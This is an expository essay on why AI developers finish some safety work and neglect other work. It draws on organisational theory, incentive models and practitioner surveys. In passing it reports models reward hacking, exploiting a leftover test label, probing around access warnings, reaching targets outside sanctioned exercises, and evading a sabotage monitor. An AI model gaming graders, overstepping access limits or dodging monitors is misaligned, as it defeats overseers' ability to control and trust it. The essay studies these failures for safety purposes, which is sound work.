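# How AI developers' engineering routines determine which safety work gets done

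## How AI models are built and released, and who does the safety work

An engineering routine is a repeated way of doing a job that people in an organisation largely take for granted, such as a release checklist or a rule for who answers alarms at night. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) rely on these routines, as any software company does, and safety work has to go through them too. How much of that work gets finished depends partly on what a company's leaders want, on competition, and on how hard the science is. It may also depend on whether the work fits an existing routine.

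A safety task is work, such as building a test or repairing a faulty training task, that aims to find, prevent or limit harm from an AI system. A company's stated priority is what it says it will work on, in policies, public commitments and speeches. Its enacted priority is what it staffs, finishes and uses. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, describes "gaps between stated values and enacted priorities" and links them to the organisations where people work. Scholars of organisations call a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice "decoupling".

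A company's records could show whether such a gap exists. They could show which of the safety tasks that people there propose get staff, which the staff finish, and which change a model or a decision. A change might be an altered training run, a new restriction on users or a delayed release.

A hypothetical company has two tests for its models. The first gives a model a coding job, locks one folder, and records whether the model tries to get in anyway. The second records whether the model deletes the log of its own mistakes. The same researcher wrote both in the same week, each takes an hour of computing, and nobody at the company thinks one matters more than the other. An engineer then adds the locked-folder test to the code that runs whenever the company saves a new version of a model. The log test remains a script that someone must remember to request. If the company then uses one test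 more than the other, this difference in routine is the likely reason, because everything else about the tests is equal. Real tests are rarely so well matched, which is much of why the evidence is hard to interpret.

### Planning and training

Developers begin a model by planning how much computing power to use, what data to collect and which abilities to aim for, and they usually set a target date. Policy staff, who write a company's commitments and deal with governments, help decide which dangers to test for. Their work is most visible at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Such a framework describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. During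 planning, the invented company assigns two days of an engineer's time to the locked-folder test but gives the log test only a line in a document.

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. The usual safety task at this stage is filtering the data, and data engineers do most of it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company filtered the model's training data partly to reduce personal information. It also improved the data's composition, among other things, to make the model behave better, according to the card.

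In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model tries tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training code adjusts the model towards the behaviour that scores well. The grader may be a set of software checks or a second model that reads the answer. Engineers call a task, with its tools and its grader, an environment. If the environment is faulty, the model learns the wrong behaviour. For example, if the grader gives full marks to a program that merely prints the expected answer, the model learns to write programs that do that. Researchers call this reward hacking. Through the same training, models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer or act. People and monitoring programs can inspect this text, which is called the chain of thought.

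The safety tasks at this stage are to examine environments before use, repair bad graders, and read samples of what the model did. Alignment researchers, who study how to make a model's behaviour match its developer's intentions, share this work with the engineers responsible for the training code. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, has separate headings for evaluating environments, monitoring training data, and deliberately trying to defeat that monitoring. By September the company's review had become more specific, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on how often the model wrote about its grader during training, on the environments that taught it to operate a computer, and on reward hacking and lying.

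Training code saves the model at intervals, and developers call each saved version a snapshot or checkpoint. By the end of training at the invented company, the locked-folder test has run on forty checkpoints, while the log test has run once, on the day its author finished it. If the failure rate on the locked-folder test jumped between the twenty-second and twenty-third checkpoints, an engineer can look up which environments went into the training mix that week.

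### Use inside the company, evaluation and release

Staff normally use a new model before the public does, often as a coding agent with access to the company's own systems. Product engineers connect it to those systems, while security staff limit what it can reach and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI tightened its rules for this stage twice in 2026, first after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models misbehaved seriously during cybersecurity testing, and again when it judged that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It encrypted the saved versions of the model and monitored all of the model's tool use through a system that pages people who can stop a job. It also required the model to pass a set of alignment tests before internal use, and paused any noncompliant workload until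 it met the new rules.

A release gate is a condition that a model must meet before release or wider use. The hypothetical locked-folder test could already serve as one, because an up-to-date result is always available. Someone would first have to set up the log test to run every time before it could be used this way.

Evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves, happens throughout development but is concentrated before release. Three kinds of team do most of it. Dangerous-capability testers measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a protected computer. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, and in 2026 the company searched the team's test transcripts after finding that models had reached the internet during cyber evaluations. Product safety staff test how the model responds to users in distress, teenagers and people attempting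 fraud. Alignment researchers check whether the model is deceptive or disregards instructions.

Many of these tests are automatic, but some need groups of people. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts in biology and chemistry work through weapons scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. It also commissioned a 16-hour exercise that paired five biologists with specialists in using language models. Anthropic reserves the right to skip such high-effort work, including uplift trials (which measure how much further people get on a dangerous task with a model's help), for models that do not advance the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change the risk assessment. OpenAI similarly skipped the hardest biological tests for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, because Luna had scored below an older model on all the easier ones.

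Both are like the invented log test, because someone decides each time whether to run them. But both companies give a sensible reason that has nothing to do with habit. Tests that someone must request also tend to be expensive, so a missing test is by itself weak evidence that a routine was the cause.

Even tests that run automatically on every version need people to notice problems and build replacements. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, discovered that some results in Anthropic's earlier system cards were mislabeled. The runs marked "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. Tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI has retired two of its older cybersecurity evaluations because recent models score near the top. It is also dropping a protein-binding test, for several reasons. One is that transcripts showed some versions of the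 model had used a label that the test's builders had left in the environment to work out how many correct answers to expect.

Senior leaders decide whether to release a model, based on a written case. At OpenAI, an internal report on safeguards (the measures around a model that block, steer or watch its behaviour) went to the Safety Advisory Group. The group made a recommendation, and the leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic has an internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job includes criticising such documents. The team reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, as did METR, an independent evaluator. The report's writers largely agreed with both reviews, and published with some disagreements still open because they considered the subject timely. In April 2026, the Stress-Testing Team received the passages that Anthropic had cut from the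 public version of a later risk report.

After release, the work shifts to monitoring. Product safety staff run the classifiers that block forbidden requests and suspend abusive accounts, and security staff look for intrusions. For Astra, OpenAI added a system that reads the chain of thought together with the model's actions and can pause or end a conversation. The system does not cover Astra in one of the company's older programming interfaces, because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. Inside the company, top-priority detections page the security team, while lower-priority ones wait. In a test where OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes avoided triggering a page.

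### What a system card contains

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic publishes one with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report that covers all its models. OpenAI's card for Astra is among the more detailed of 2026. It opens with a summary and a short account of training and internal use. Most of the rest is test results on harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, health advice, factual errors, alignment, how easily the model can be monitored, and dangerous capabilities. The card then describes the safeguards. OpenAI concludes that Astra reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and the "High" level in biology and chemistry, but falls short of "High" in the ability to improve AI.

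| What the test counts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (predecessor) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks hidden in files or web pages that succeed within 15 attempts (run by Gray Swan) | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| Runs in which the model looks for a way round an access warning | 19% | 64% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 34 | 73 |
| Chains of thought of medium length that obey an instruction about their own form or content (a high figure is bad for monitoring) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
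| Hacking challenges on real software and hardware that the model solves, out of 226 (run by the security company Irregular) | 86 | 34 |
| Score on a health test for professional use | 64.7 | 60.5 |

Outside testers can get different results from the developer's own. OpenAI planted a forbidden target in a set of very hard hacking problems and saw no attacks on it from Astra, while the predecessor attacked it in 55.4% of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Both findings can be right because the situations differ, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would think better of the model. OpenAI also changed the card within three weeks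 of publication, adding warnings about how far its alignment results generalise and correcting the health scores, which a misconfigured test had distorted.

A system card is incomplete evidence about which safety tasks get done. It lists the tests that staff finished but not the proposals that nobody took up, so readers cannot tell what share of the proposed work was done. If the hypothetical company had never run its log test, a reader of its system card would not have noticed that anything was missing.

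A poor result also doesn't prove that a company neglected the work. OpenAI calls preserving chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of its research, but it reports that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor. The company already had tests, had widened its monitoring, and was still investigating the cause when it released the model. By the definition above, OpenAI enacted this priority as well as stating it, and the difficulty of the science explains the decline at least as well as any routine does.

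### Two fields of evidence

Research on how companies do this work comes from two overlapping fields. The older one studies responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related concerns in AI products. It often looks at people in ordinary product companies, such as a data scientist at a bank who checks whether a lending model treats women and men alike. The other field studies safety at frontier developers. Bengio and colleagues separate the two by kind of risk. Their 2026 report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leaves fairness, accountability and privacy to other assessments. The 2025 report in the same series also covered bias and privacy. Developers do not separate the two so clearly. Anthropic's card has a bias benchmark a few dozen pages after its weapons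 tests, and OpenAI's has a section on users under 18.

The fields also differ in what researchers can observe. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, three involved observing and questioning people as they worked, and two used controlled experiments. The studies therefore offer accounts from people at many companies but little direct observation. There are few frontier developers, and much of what outsiders know about their daily work comes from documents the companies wrote.

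Findings about fairness testing may not hold for alignment research, or the reverse. A fairness tester at a bank works on one product, with known customers and a law that names the protected groups. An alignment researcher at a frontier developer may have no agreed measure of success but far more money. OpenAI, for example, used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a high-end AI chip for one measured part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards. Deng and colleagues report that companies in finance, human resources and healthcare often made fairness testing a formal requirement but then rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. If the same gap between rule and practice appeared at a frontier developer with hundreds of safety staff, it would need a different cause. They also found that fairness testing has become habitual for some developers, especially where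 the employer supports learning the tools. That finding is more likely to apply to frontier developers, because engineers at both kinds of company build software in similar ways, but it would still need to be confirmed there.

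## Theories of why organisations do some safety work and leave other work undone

Economists, sociologists and safety engineers have long studied why organisations finish some jobs and neglect others that seem just as important. Most of their theories are older than today's AI companies, but each implies different evidence that a researcher could look for in a developer's records.

### Routines as memory and as practice

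The idea that routines steer companies owes much to the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), they argued that firms mostly repeat what they already do rather than work out the best action each time, much as a person uses a skill without thinking through each movement. In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues identify three roles that routines play in Nelson and Winter's book. Routines resemble genes because they determine which firms survive in their market. They hold a firm's knowledge, since firms "remember by doing". They also act as truces between people whose interests differ.

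If companies remember by doing, the invented company will keep running its locked-folder test after the author leaves, but the log test will drop out of use even though the script is still in storage. The idea of a truce leads to a different prediction. Suppose product engineers and safety staff have settled on two days of testing before each release. Neither side likes the arrangement, but they have stopped arguing about it. Anyone who proposes a third day restarts the argument, so staff may resist a test even if it takes little effort and they all consider it useful.

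Routines pass on the lessons of experience but not the history behind them (Levitt and March, 1988). People can therefore run a test for years without knowing what it was for, and may not notice when it stops working. The mislabelled runs that Gray Swan found in Anthropic's results seem to be an example.

Researchers who watched people at work came to doubt that routines are automatic. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, distinguish two aspects of a routine. The "ostensive" aspect is people's general idea of the routine, and the "performative" aspect is what particular people do at a particular time and place. A written procedure is neither, though managers and researchers often mistake it for the routine. Feldman and colleagues describe a study of filing in triplicate, a procedure with seven clearly defined steps.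 Real cases did not fit the steps neatly, so people used their judgement and made the result look as if they had followed the sequence.

Engineers at an AI company could complete the same release checklist in different ways. One might "review the training environments" by reading two hundred tasks and another by glancing at the folder names, and both would tick the box. This variation can also help safety. An engineer who repairs one faulty grader may start checking graders before every training run, and colleagues may copy the habit without being told to. New software does not guarantee such a habit. In *Designing routines*, Pentland and Feldman (2008) use a failed software rollout to argue that designing a tool does not determine how people will use it. A company that builds a platform for safety tests may therefore find that few people use it.

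A theory in which routines explain both stability and change is hard to refute. Its vocabulary is also unsettled. Matsubayashi (2025) reviewed how the theory's two main authors use "ostensive" and found that the meaning has shifted since 2003 and remains ambiguous. The theory is most useful as advice about which evidence to examine first: to learn what a developer does, a researcher should read the logs of test runs before the checklist.

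### Formal policies and daily work

Feldman and Pentland explain how practice can differ from a written rule, but not why an organisation would tolerate the difference for years. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the best-known answer in *Institutionalized Organizations*, which introduced the term "decoupling". They argue that organisations often set up departments and procedures because outsiders expect them. Laws, public opinion and professional training define what a proper school or company looks like. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy and money, whether or not the new structure works. One of their examples is the safety department, which accountants assign a value even if nobody can measure what it contributes.

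General rules often fit the work badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch, so the organisation inspects less. Managers hand the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid data about results. Hospitals ignore their cure rates, for instance, and schools play down measures of achievement. Staff and outsiders carry on in good faith, each assuming the others are doing their jobs. Meyer and Rowan treat open cynicism as a separate response, and a poor one, because it destroys the legitimacy the formal structure was supposed to bring.

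They expect this to happen most where results are hard to judge, and they name research and development units alongside schools. Staff at a frontier developer can easily see whether a model solves more coding problems, but can rarely tell whether a safety framework has prevented any harm. The theory predicts that a single company will check capabilities more closely than safety. It also predicts that companies in an industry will look alike on paper but differ in practice. The spread of frontier safety frameworks fits the prediction that companies will look alike on paper, although companies that face the same risks might write similar documents anyway.

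Whether a company checks that its framework works would be better evidence. OpenAI tested how easily it could monitor Astra's reasoning and published the poor result. This counts against a strong version of the theory, because an organisation protecting its formal policies from inspection would have had good reason not to run that test.

### Warning signs, drift and accidents

Safety practice can also weaken gradually while the policy stays the same. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with seals that some engineers distrusted. The shuttle broke apart and all seven people aboard died. The seals were rubber rings meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets, and the gas had damaged them on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers investigated,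 decided that enough margin remained, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. The next safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement, and they then accepted somewhat worse damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that people mostly followed the rules, under production pressure they had come to take for granted, and she rejected the popular account that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

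Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, put more weight on authority. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures colder than the rockets were built for, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor. The two explanations predict different evidence at an AI developer. If deviance has become normal, staff will sincerely regard a bad result as acceptable, and their thresholds will loosen a little after each uneventful release. If authority is the problem, staff will keep objecting, and the company's records will contain objections that someone overruled.

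System cards may encourage normalisation because they usually compare a model with its predecessor. Astra still looked for a way round an access warning in about one run in five, which is a real improvement on the older model's figure but might alarm someone who saw it alone. Clearer evidence of normalisation would be a figure that gets worse from model to model while the developer accepts it in each report.

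The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how an organisation can move towards an accident without anyone misreading a warning. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured an organisation's possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff cannot cope with the workload if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of doing their jobs to avoid overload. Both pressures push the work towards the accident boundary, and people may not know where that is until they cross it.

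At an AI company, staff might read 500 samples from one training run, 300 from the next and 100 from the one after. Each cut would seem reasonable because the previous one had done no visible harm. A record of the hours spent on review for each release would show the trend. Companies often add checks after an incident, as OpenAI did in 2026. This is consistent with the theory, since an incident shows people where the boundary was. If a company kept adding checks through years of heavy competition and no incidents, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

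More care might help on Vaughan's and Rasmussen's accounts, but the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that it would for some technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. An extra safety device adds parts and interactions, and may itself cause an accident. Other researchers, including Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, which run complex and dangerous operations with few serious accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of this work, such organisations pay attention to small irregularities, value maintenance, have people with overlapping duties check one another, and investigate failures to improve the system rather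 than to find someone to blame.

This dispute affects whether undone safety work is a loss. On Perrow's view, an engineer who declines to add a fifth monitoring program to a coding agent may be making the system safer. On the other view, the missing monitor is usually a loss if someone would have maintained it. Kroll and colleagues follow the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that extra controls help when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. Removing the hazard is better still. For example, a developer could cut off an agent's internet access instead of adding a program to watch what the agent does online.

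### Rewards and measurement

These theories explain little about why an engineer with a free afternoon picks one task over another. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is the argument over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

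A small version of their model has two tasks. An engineer puts effort t1 into product features and t2 into safety. Each unit of effort brings a reward, a1 for features and a2 for safety, which could be money, promotion or the respect of colleagues. Effort also has a personal cost:

cost = (t1² + t2²)/2 + g·t1·t2

Because of the squared terms, each further hour on a task is harder than the last. The number g, here between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete for the engineer's time and energy. The engineer chooses the efforts that make total reward minus cost as large as possible. At that point, the reward for a little more of each task equals its extra cost:

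a1 = t1 + g·t2

a2 = t2 + g·t1

Solving the two equations for safety effort gives:

t2 = (a2 − g·a1)/(1 − g²)

Suppose that g is 0.5 and both rewards are 0.5. Safety effort and feature effort are then both (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 1/3. If the company raises the feature reward to 1 and leaves the safety reward unchanged, safety effort falls to (0.5 − 0.5)/0.75, or 0, and feature effort rises to 1. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how managers could end safety work without deciding to cut it.

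To bring safety effort back to 1/3, the company would have to raise the safety reward to 0.75. It could also make the tasks compete less. If g were 0, safety effort would be 0.5 however large the feature reward was. The engineer who added the locked-folder test to the training code reduced this competition in a similar way, because running the test no longer took time away from other work. The incentive model and the theory of routines can therefore explain the same outcome.

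The obvious remedy is to reward safety work more, but that is difficult when nobody can measure it well. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that every measure of performance contains some random error. If the error is large, a worker can do an excellent job and receive little for it. Most people dislike that risk and want compensation for bearing it, so strong rewards based on a poor measure are expensive for the employer. When the tasks do not compete, the best reward for a task is:

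a = B/(1 + r·c·v)

Here B is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, c is how quickly the effort gets harder, and v is the variance of the error. If B, r and c are all 1, a task with a variance of 0.25 gets a reward of 0.8, while one with a variance of 4 gets 0.2. The employer values the two tasks equally but rewards the first four times as strongly. Feature work tends to resemble the first task, since companies can count users and sales. Safety work tends to resemble the second, since its best result is often that nothing happens, and a test that finds no problem may mean either that the model is safe or that the test is bad.

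In the model, an employer that cannot measure an important task at all should weaken the rewards for the competing task. In the extreme case, where an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other, the best contract pays a fixed wage. So if a company offers large rewards for launches and expects the same people to do unmeasured safety work, the model implies that the company has either designed the job badly or values the safety work less than it says.

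Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one employee the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another employee the rest. A separate safety team fits this advice, but some tasks are hard to divide. For example, a factory worker can always trade care for speed, and so can an engineer who writes both a training task and its grader. Another option is to restrict what people may do. On this view, rigid bureaucratic rules are a reasonable response to poor measurement, which is a point in favour of release gates.

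The evidence for the model comes from businesses very unlike an AI laboratory. Electronics firms, for example, tended to employ their own salespeople where they found individual sales hard to measure, and used independent agents elsewhere. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that the model suits piece rates and commissions best. Many safety researchers also care about the work itself, and in the model such people do some of it without reward. Balmaceda (2011) finds in *Job Design and Incentives* that firms have less reason to narrow employees' jobs when moral standards motivate those employees. A company with committed staff might therefore do better to leave some safety work with ordinary engineers.

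Strong rewards for safety can also backfire. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned at a workshop on managing AI risks that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents (National Academies, *Safety in Context*, 2025). Similarly, a team paid a bonus for low counts of model misbehaviour would have a reason to write easier tests.

### Lessons from earlier disasters

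Kroll and colleagues combine many of these ideas and apply them to AI. They argue that people usually knew about the dangers before a disaster, but organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They list six recurring problems: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant time pressure, unwillingness to hear bad news, the belief that safe parts make a safe system, and the habit of shifting responsibility to operators and users. In AI, they see companies treating benchmark scores as proof of safety, giving safety reviewers no veto, and sending uncomfortable findings through lawyers and publicity staff.

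Some of their cases apply well to AI companies. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The risk department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, and it failed in the run that followed. An AI company could likewise rewrite a safety test after an unwelcome result. It would matter when and why the company changed the test, because staff also have good reasons to change tests. OpenAI, for example, retired evaluations that had become too easy.

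Other cases are weaker. Kroll and colleagues cite the submarine USS *Scorpion* to illustrate the danger of rushing. It sank in 1968 after the US Navy had shortened its overhaul, but a naval court of inquiry could not establish why it sank. The cases are also all disasters, and plenty of hurried companies with poor incentives never have one. To measure how much these conditions raise the risk, researchers would need to compare similar organisations that did and did not have accidents.

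The claims about AI companies are also general, and frontier developers fit them only partly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, which fits the claim that reviewers have no veto. But the company's pause on noncompliant internal work does not fit the claim that shipping takes priority over mitigation.

A deeper difference is that engineers could name the part that might fail on Challenger and the conditions that made failure likely, whereas alignment researchers often cannot say how they would detect a model that hides its intentions. No improvement in company culture would give them a way to do so. Kroll and colleagues set aside risks from hypothetical future AI, so their argument applies best to dangers that someone inside the company has already found and does not cover much of what alignment researchers are preparing for.

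Kroll and colleagues' most convincing comparison comes from the software industry. Site reliability engineering is the practice of keeping large online services running, and its main tool is the error budget. A team agrees in advance how much failure it will accept, say 43 minutes of downtime a month. If the service exceeds that allowance, the team postpones new features. Leaders can usually overrule the budget, but engineers deliberately make this harder, for instance by requiring a written review afterwards. The standard textbook on the practice says that error budgets remove politics from the negotiation. Kroll and colleagues disagree. They think the budget works because leaders have committed themselves before they face pressure to launch.

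AI developers employ engineers who already know this system, so they could use something like it for safety, such as an allowance for serious misbehaviour by internal coding agents. But harm from a model is much harder to count than downtime, which software can measure by the second. Downtime also drives away the company's own customers, while harm from a model may fall on people who have never paid the company anything. Kroll and colleagues accept that, where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the commitment to safety has to come from regulation or other outside pressure.

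Appointing an official critic may not be enough. In experiments on group decisions, an assigned devil's advocate had little effect if the others regarded the criticism as a formality. Critics need independence, information, protection and some influence on the outcome. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team has had at least the information, since it saw what the company cut from a public risk report. A count of the decisions that changed after the team objected would be better evidence of its influence.

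### Four rival explanations

Four main theories could explain why a company leaves a safety task undone. The task may not fit any existing routine. Leaders may have considered it but chosen speed because of competition. The results may be so hard to measure that nobody gets credit for them. Or nobody may know how to do the task. Each theory could be wrong, and each implies a different remedy.

| Explanation | What should get the task done | What would count against the explanation |
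|---|---|---|
| No routine | Adding the task to a training run, checklist or duty rota that staff already use | The task has a place in a routine, and staff still skip it or ignore its results |
| Leaders' choices under competition | A leader who delays a release for it, or a rival who slows down | Leaders asked for it and gave it people and time, but it stayed undone |
| Weak measurement | A measure that staff and managers trust | Tasks with clear measures stall as often as tasks without them |
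| Difficult science | A new method or discovery | A proven and affordable method exists, and the company does not use it |

The explanations overlap. A chief executive who wants a new model every three months is choosing that schedule under competitive pressure, but after a few years it becomes a routine that nobody questions. Similarly, developing a better measure may require a scientific advance. Even a detailed history of one abandoned test might therefore support several explanations.

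The best evidence would come from changing one factor while holding the others constant. A company with twenty proposed tests of similar cost and importance could choose ten at random and add them to its automatic runs. Six months later, it could count how many tests in each group had led it to change a training run or a release. It would have to count these decisions rather than how often the tests ran, because automatic tests run more often. If the two groups changed decisions equally often, the lack of a routine was not what had held the tests back.

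The effect of competition is harder to isolate because no company can randomise when its rivals release models. Researchers could compare the safety work a company finished in the weeks before and after a rival's surprise launch. A company could test the scientific explanation by giving an abandoned problem to outside researchers with enough computing power and no release date to meet. If they solved it quickly with known methods, something other than difficulty had stopped the company.

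Testing these theories requires internal records that companies seldom share, so most researchers ask employees instead. In the studies that Kroll and colleagues cite, practitioners report that organisational structures and incentives hinder their work. Employees know which tasks they dropped, but they may not have been present when leaders decided what to fund. Someone who lacked both time and a workable method may also remember only the lack of time.

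## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues is the fullest collection of what employees have told researchers. They started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases for words such as "fairness", "harm" and "safety". In broader databases, such as PubMed and Web of Science, they looked through the first 300 results of each query. They then checked the references in the papers they had found, and later papers that cited them, until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that drew on people who work on AI in industry. The review therefore excludes companies' own accounts of training errors.

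Most of the 161 studies they found used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 studies and averaged 201 respondents, though their size varied widely, and 26 studies used workshops of about a dozen people. Some studies combined methods. Hardly any observed people at work or ran an experiment. This mix is good for discovering obstacles that an outsider would not have thought of, but much worse for measuring how many safety tasks each obstacle stopped.

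### Why responsible AI work gets lower priority

In more than 120 of the 161 papers, researchers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. These reports run from 2019 to 2025, so the problem has persisted beyond the field's early years. However, a paper may be counted because a single interviewee mentioned the problem. More than 120 papers also report that the people doing the work lack expertise or training, so at least 81 papers must report both problems. The counts cannot show which problem left a particular test undone. An untrained employee may do a test badly even with plenty of time, but the lack of training may itself result from low priority, since a company that cared about the test could have trained someone.

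The reports are more useful for their detail about how safety work loses out. Responsible AI staff often have to work within the timelines and budgets of the team building the model or product. Suppose a product team has six weeks until launch and finishes its model at the end of the fifth. The fairness tester has one week, however long the test needs, and loses three days of it if the model is three days late. The tester loses this time because testing usually comes last, without anyone deciding to weaken the test. Practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 said that time limits had kept them to superficial bias checks when they could have gone deeper.

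Other obstacles look more like decisions. Practitioners told researchers that leaders resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Companies assign software engineers and data scientists to core models first, which leaves few people to test for fairness or explain how a model reaches its results. Even managers who work on responsible AI often assign new staff to product and model development. The shortage tends to get worse because overworked specialists burn out and their colleagues choose projects with more resources.

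The available tools also limit what people can do, because most test a model's outputs and few help with earlier stages such as labelling data or choosing which information a model should use. A bank might train a lending model on past decisions by loan officers who judged women more harshly than men. A standard fairness toolkit could show that the finished model rejects too many women, but by then the bank would have paid for the data and announced a launch date. Adding a data check to the bank's routine would help only if a good one existed.

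Practitioners also worry that their work is turning into box-ticking. According to Deng and colleagues, Balayn and others found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. Fairness metrics can conflict, so someone who runs enough of them has a good chance of finding a flattering result. These practitioners had a testing routine but learned very little from it, which suggests that making a safety task routine is not enough to get it done properly.

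Staff at start-ups recognise that they should check for bias and explain their models, but a company that may run out of money next year has little time for either and rarely has a dedicated team. Start-ups also have fewer settled habits than large companies, so competition and lack of money are more likely than routine to explain why they do little of this work.

### What has changed since 2019

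Some of the best evidence about the early years comes from *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021). In late 2019, the researchers interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, in jobs ranging from engineering to law and marketing. Fourteen worked on responsible AI by themselves, and 11 did so as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Most described employers that acted only after bad publicity or under legal pressure. Some had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a product.

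Volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and lost customers, and practitioners had to describe their results in those terms even where they did not apply. Some practitioners considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than missing ones. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed. The volunteers had no routine to follow and investigated because they cared enough to, sometimes at a risk to their careers.

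Studies published since 2023 describe better practices than earlier ones. Some participants now have the job title of responsible AI engineer, AI ethics specialist or policy analyst. Fairness specialists in these studies have permanent testing pipelines, whereas developers in the older studies discovered bias by chance or started a fairness check after an informal chat at work. Data scientists and product managers who once ignored fairness checklists have started adapting them and building them into the tools they already use. Some companies keep internal databases of failures that users report.

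Two recent studies found that good documentation of model evaluations counts towards some practitioners' performance targets. Deng and colleagues think this helps people keep going with laborious work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of incentives would also predict such targets, because managers can measure documentation more easily than safety. But it implies a risk that someone with a documentation target has a reason to write a thorough report on a faulty AI model and less reason to repair it.

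The trend is probably real but may be smaller than it appears in the studies. The most convincing comparison in the review is by Vaast (2025), who returned in 2023 to the 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most other comparisons are between different people at different companies. As companies create specialist jobs, researchers can also recruit the people who hold them, and a study of fairness specialists is bound to find some fairness testing. Still, the creation of those jobs is itself some evidence of the trend.

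The improvement is consistent with the finding about low priority. A company can have a permanent testing pipeline and still give the people who run it only one week to test before launch. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners still reported large staffing differences between responsible AI and core development.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied how large technology companies absorb or ignore ethical advice. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours at talks and other events. They identified product launches, performance metrics and frequent reorganisations as the main barriers.

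Engineers and product managers mostly welcomed the ethics staff, but resistance began when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product teams often asked for advice between training a model and releasing it, when any serious change would mean a delay. Interviewees had better experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage, because their suggestions could still shape the product. Similar advice apparently had more effect when it came earlier, which is some of the better interview evidence that routines matter. However, teams that ask early may also care more. Leaders also set the launch dates, often with investors in mind, so habit alone did not determine the timing.

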